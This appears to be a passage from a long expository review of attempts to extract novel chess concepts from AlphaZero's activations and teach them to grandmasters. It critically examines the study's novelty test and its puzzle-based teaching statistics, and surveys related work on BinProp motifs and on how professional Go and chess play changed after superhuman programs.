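Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test partly because judging novelty by eye is subjective. Almost any complicated chess idea resembles a more general one, such as a sacrifice for long-term advantage, but can still be new in the kind of position where AlphaZero uses it. Any description in ordinary words will also make the idea sound familiar, a problem their method avoids by not producing a description.

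But the test measures only whether a direction in AlphaZero's activations is less prominent when the network processes a sample of grandmaster games, not whether experts know the idea. Grandmasters know many plans that they seldom play. Some are too risky in a timed game against a human, and others work only if the opponent allows them. Schut and colleagues note that people play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, including lack of time and energy, while AlphaZero trains to play the best move. A plan could be absent from human games for that reason even if every grandmaster knew it. The sample of 17,184 positions is also a very small part of what people have played.

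The test may also reject concepts that are new to humans, because a vector that combines familiar directions in an unfamiliar way is easy to rebuild from human games. Yet the team concludes that the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that depart from human principles. If such combinations are the most interesting part of M − H, the novelty score is not well suited to finding them.

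What counts as novel also changes over time. In the interview about AlphaGo, Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, first rediscovered the standard human corner sequences, then replaced some of them with sequences of its own that professionals now study. Chess players have been able to learn from AlphaZero's games since December 2017, so the same concept could pass the filter when compared with older human games and fail when compared with newer ones.

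The search finds only concepts that a single sparse direction can represent, and it explains each plan with one concept, though a plan may depend on several. It also covered only standard chess positions, as Lomasov and colleagues point out.

The team tried to connect the new concepts with known ones by fitting a graph whose links depend on how strongly two concept vectors are related and how often they occur together. One new concept had positive links to White's space and to recapturing pieces. These links suggest what the concept is about but don't define it, so the team also gave example positions to four grandmasters to see whether experts could use them to learn concepts that no one could put into words.

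### Later methods

Outsiders can't rerun the extraction on AlphaZero. Nobody appears to have published a full replication on Leela, although Poupart's study also contrasted good continuations with worse ones. Later work has mostly changed the method for teaching people the concepts.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that people should learn a machine's concepts in conversation with it. For a superhuman chess concept, the model would give examples and set quizzes to find out what the person has misunderstood. The person would then predict whether the concept applies to new positions. This tests understanding more directly than asking for the right move, because a strong player may find the move for another reason. However, this is only a proposal, and a chess network such as AlphaZero can't hold a conversation.

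Press and Golubev also contrast a better line with a worse one, but they don't use activations. In their method, BinProp, a language model writes short programs that check a yes-or-no property of any position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. BinProp keeps a program, called a motif, if its property holds more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and it doesn't overlap too much with the others. To explain a move, BinProp selects motifs that tend to be true after the engine's move and false after a weaker alternative.

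They also devised a test of whether a motif captures anything general. The motif must hold in unseen positions that follow the better move and keep its advantage. It must not hold in positions that follow the weaker move, or in "nearby negatives", where the player begins with the better move but later loses the advantage. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. In one example, the motif that Black has a pawn on d6 separates the two moves perfectly but also holds in a nearby negative, so it has little to do with why the position is good. Applying the same test to Schut and colleagues' vectors would show whether they respond to the plan itself or to the kind of position it occurs in.

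The language model Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% on this test with direct prompting and 29.6% with BinProp. In Go, where KataGo was the judge, the model's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. Fifteen titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error includes 50%.

BinProp's motifs are mostly in human terms, as expected from models that learned about chess from people's writing. A few are strange, such as one that counts material only in the rectangle between c3 and f6 and requires a two-point lead there. This isn't much of a discovery about chess, since a player who leads in the centre of the board will often lead overall. Press and Golubev also don't claim that their motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning.

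Their results could still help to locate ideas that people lack. The best model scored 29.6%, but when Press and Golubev picked, with hindsight, the best of the motifs that all eight models had selected for each position, the average rose to 66.0%. Hindsight inflates that figure, but much of the gap probably comes from choosing the wrong familiar idea rather than from an inadequate human vocabulary. The positions where every motif fails would be a more promising place to look for new concepts, provided that someone first removes those explained by a short forced line that Stockfish finds.

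## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A concept vector can pass the filters for teachability and novelty and still mean nothing to a person. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach four grandmasters some of the vectors that passed, using only example positions and AlphaZero's lines of play. All four grandmasters hold or have held a world championship title. According to the preprint, three are rated between 2700 and 2800 and the fourth between 2600 and 2700.

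### Three rounds of puzzles

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a prototype of its concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In the first round, the grandmasters solved the puzzles unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and in the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

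The grandmasters worked at home, with about two hours for the first round, one for the second and two for the third. A grandmaster with 12 puzzles per round therefore had roughly ten minutes for each puzzle in the first and third rounds. The published article's count of 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster includes the first set twice, so each saw 24 to 32 different puzzles.

Grandmasters got no credit for finding AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. This rule reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it requires someone to judge the grandmasters' reasoning.

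### What the scores can support

The preprint gives only percentages, but the 2025 article gives the number of puzzles each grandmaster solved.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives 44% for the fourth grandmaster, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. Either the team later dropped a puzzle or one version has a misprint, but the discrepancy makes little difference.

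If each puzzle is an independent trial, the rise of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points. Nearly half of the gain comes from the first grandmaster, who started at zero and so could only improve. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, and the average gain was 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. That figure looks too small. The most uniform set of whole-number changes that fits their description is five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three of 0 and two losses of 1. These have a standard deviation of 1.14, so the standard error is at least

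1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32,

unless the team calculated it in some way that the article does not explain. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. An ordinary t-test would still call this significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. A cruder test that only counts 8 rises against 2 falls gives 0.11.

Even if the improvement is real, it may have little to do with the concepts. The study had no control group, and the 2025 article did not add one. The grandmasters may have learned in the first two rounds that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles and that AlphaZero tends to play long manoeuvres and sacrifices. The article acknowledges that the puzzles may have primed them to look for strange moves, but argues that players at this level look for such moves anyway and so are harder to prime. These players still missed three quarters of the solutions in the first round,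 so a hint could have helped them.

The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after the teaching. The team divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, so differences in difficulty add noise but don't favour the last round.

A more important problem is that only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that they did not restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move. A grandmaster who chose an equally good alternative therefore got no credit, and one who learned to guess which of two good moves AlphaZero would choose would have gained points without playing better. The team could check for this in the answers it already has by using a strong engine to measure how much worse each chosen move was than the best one, before and after the lesson.

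A better design would include last-round puzzles from a concept the grandmaster had not studied. If scores rose as much on those puzzles as on the studied concepts, the grandmaster would have learned something more general than the concepts taught. A better design would also teach other grandmasters with positions chosen only because AlphaZero's move is surprising. If they improved just as much, extracting the concept vectors would have added nothing to the teaching.

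### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster seems to have learned the concept they were taught, solving none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. This is weak evidence on its own, since a player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two of four 26% of the time. But the positions show the kind of idea the method finds.

In one of them, White is choosing its ninth move. The grandmaster put the bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead. Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as if White had played the bishop to e3 at once, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

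In AlphaZero's main line, exchanges on d4 bring White's queen to that square, and Black's knight jumps to g4, opening a bishop's line of attack on the queen. Instead of moving the queen, White captures the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth about nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, worth about six together. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

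Club players know that a bishop on g5 can provoke a pawn move that may weaken the king, but it is much less obvious that the weakness would justify a queen sacrifice several moves later.

In the second puzzle for this concept, which looks quite different, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero begins with a quiet queen move to d2. In one line, White later gives up the b-pawn, one of the king's defenders, to gain space and open the position. The article says that the grandmaster found the idea "useful" but "not natural". In the full comment, the grandmaster applies "useful" to the queen move, which stops a black knight from reaching e4 and protects the pawn on f4, and "not natural" to the plan of preparing the b-pawn's advance. So the grandmaster could explain the first move in familiar terms and found only the plan behind it strange.

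The team suggests that the two puzzles share tactics that exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would cover a great deal of good chess, and the team concedes that the shared element may not be clear. The graph of links to human-labelled concepts helps a little. The concept has positive links to space and recapturing, but also a negative link from space. The team's explanation is that a plan to gain space is more likely when White has little to begin with.

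If the two positions share only a direction in AlphaZero's activations, a grandmaster can't learn a general idea by comparing them. The improvement from zero to two would then have another cause, such as chance or a greater willingness to consider sacrifices.

### A concept that did not get through

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a concept that the grandmaster studying it did not learn. In the puzzles for this concept, AlphaZero favors space (room for a player's pieces behind the pawns) over material, and the solutions include pawn advances to g4 and a4. The graph links the concept to rooks and king safety, which is plausible because pushing pawns can open lines for rooks and remove a king's shelter.

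A strong player has good reasons to be wary of such moves. Pawns cannot move backwards, so a mistaken advance is permanent, and lost material is easier to measure than extra space. It may take many examples to learn when the space is worth the material. The grandmaster had four examples and about an hour for all the concepts together, whereas the student network went through its positions 50 times.

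Four puzzles before the lesson and four after it can't show whether a grandmaster failed to learn a concept because it was too hard, because the lesson was too short, or because the vector mixed several ideas. They also can't show much about the concepts that grandmasters did seem to learn.

### New knowledge or a new ranking

The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one remarked that an idea was "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. Yet the descriptions of these ideas use familiar terms such as space, weak pawns and exposed kings. Schut and colleagues think people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which ideas they consider relevant to a position. Human players learn principles that guide where they look. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and shifts play more readily from one side of the board to the other.

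Another of their examples fits this account well. White has a queen and rooks near Black's exposed king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 so that its pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but according to the team it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Players know how to regroup their pieces but wouldn't consider doing it in this position.

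Stockfish's old evaluation, v = φ(s)ᵀw, makes the difference between new knowledge and a new ranking more exact. A player has a new idea if they use a feature that is missing from φ(s), but only a different ranking of old ideas if they disagree just about the weights **w**. The move to c1 could come from different weights, with less on an immediate attack and more on the long-term placement of the pieces.

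The bishop move to g5 doesn't fit either description. A pawn on h6 is a small weakness in any human evaluation, and giving it somewhat more weight would not justify sacrificing a queen. In AlphaZero's line, the sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6, and a weighted sum of separate features can't express that dependence. It resembles the interactions between stones that Zhou and colleagues measured in Go.

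Knowing when familiar features combine in this way is chess knowledge, and the team's definition counts it as such. But AlphaZero may have found the sacrifice by searching in this one position, in which case there is no general idea to learn. The team could have tested whether the grandmaster had learned a general idea by showing pairs of new positions that differ only in a detail like the h-pawn and asking in which the sacrifice works. The published examples support the claim that AlphaZero applies familiar ideas where people do not, but none of them clearly requires a feature that chess players have never named.

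### Professional Go after superhuman programs

Go offers a much larger, uncontrolled experiment, since professionals have studied with superhuman programs for years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move, and the quality of the human move was

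100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move),

with both win rates estimated by KataGo in per cent. A move that cost the player three percentage points scored 97.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available. After 2016, players also tended to reach a sequence of moves absent from all earlier games in the database earlier in the game than the previous trend would predict.

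Shin and colleagues then estimated how the quality of these novel moves had changed, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. They suggest that programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. But novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves before 2016, so they were still about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Each game also has only one novel move. If a game has 60 moves in the data, that move accounts for about 3% of the total improvement, although it may lead to positions in which better moves are easier to find.

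The team tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. The improvement remained after they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record barely changed the trend in novelty.

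These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. They don't rule out that players learned what kinds of moves KataGo rates highly, since a move can differ from KataGo's first choice and still rate highly. The study uses KataGo to score every move, just as the grandmaster study uses AlphaZero. This is less of a problem here because the measure gives nearly full credit to a good alternative.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), gives a better idea of how the players learned. It used Leela Zero to judge 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, players could study its games, but the quality of their moves hardly changed. It improved clearly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero became public and players could see a program's win rates and intended lines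 for any position. Most of the gain was in the first 50 moves. Professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs did not improve.

The 2020 study concludes that people learn more from a program's reasoning than from its actions. That may be right, but other differences could also have contributed. Leela Zero gave players unlimited examples and immediate answers about their own games, players had had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas by the time they used it, and soldiers presumably had less time to practise. Still, the result suggests that the grandmasters received a rather limited lesson, because they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but could not ask what was wrong with their own moves. Schut and colleagues propose allowing such questions in future work.

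### How much human play has changed

The programs have changed Go openings less than many players expected. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly tracking the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change has since returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early twentieth century had invented many. A map of games based on their first 50 moves also shows no new clusters.

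Beheim's result is compatible with the rise in novelty. Players can find new continuations within old openings, and two moves are too few to reveal a new corner sequence. But Beheim also found that opening fashions had been changing faster since the internet arrived, so programs may not be the only reason players now leave known sequences sooner.

Human and machine openings may be similar for two reasons. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many human openings on its own, which Beheim takes as a sign that centuries of human exploration had worked well. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) suggests that players have also copied programs. It describes an analysis of 300 years of games in which agreement between human moves and those of a program like AlphaGo Zero rose steeply from 2017.

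In chess, neural networks have had no comparable effect on the measured quality of elite play. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that play improved mostly steadily over four decades, with no significant effect from neural-network engines. The data on the top 20 players end in 2021, only about three years after Leela made AlphaZero's methods available to everyone. Chess players had also been training with programs stronger than themselves since the early 2000s, so they had less to gain than Go players, who had no such programs before 2016.

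People can also change how they play without much change in their average move quality. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero "my hero" in June 2019 and credited it with making him "a very different player in terms of style". If the old and new styles are about equally strong, an engine that scores each move by how much it worsens the player's position will show little difference between them.
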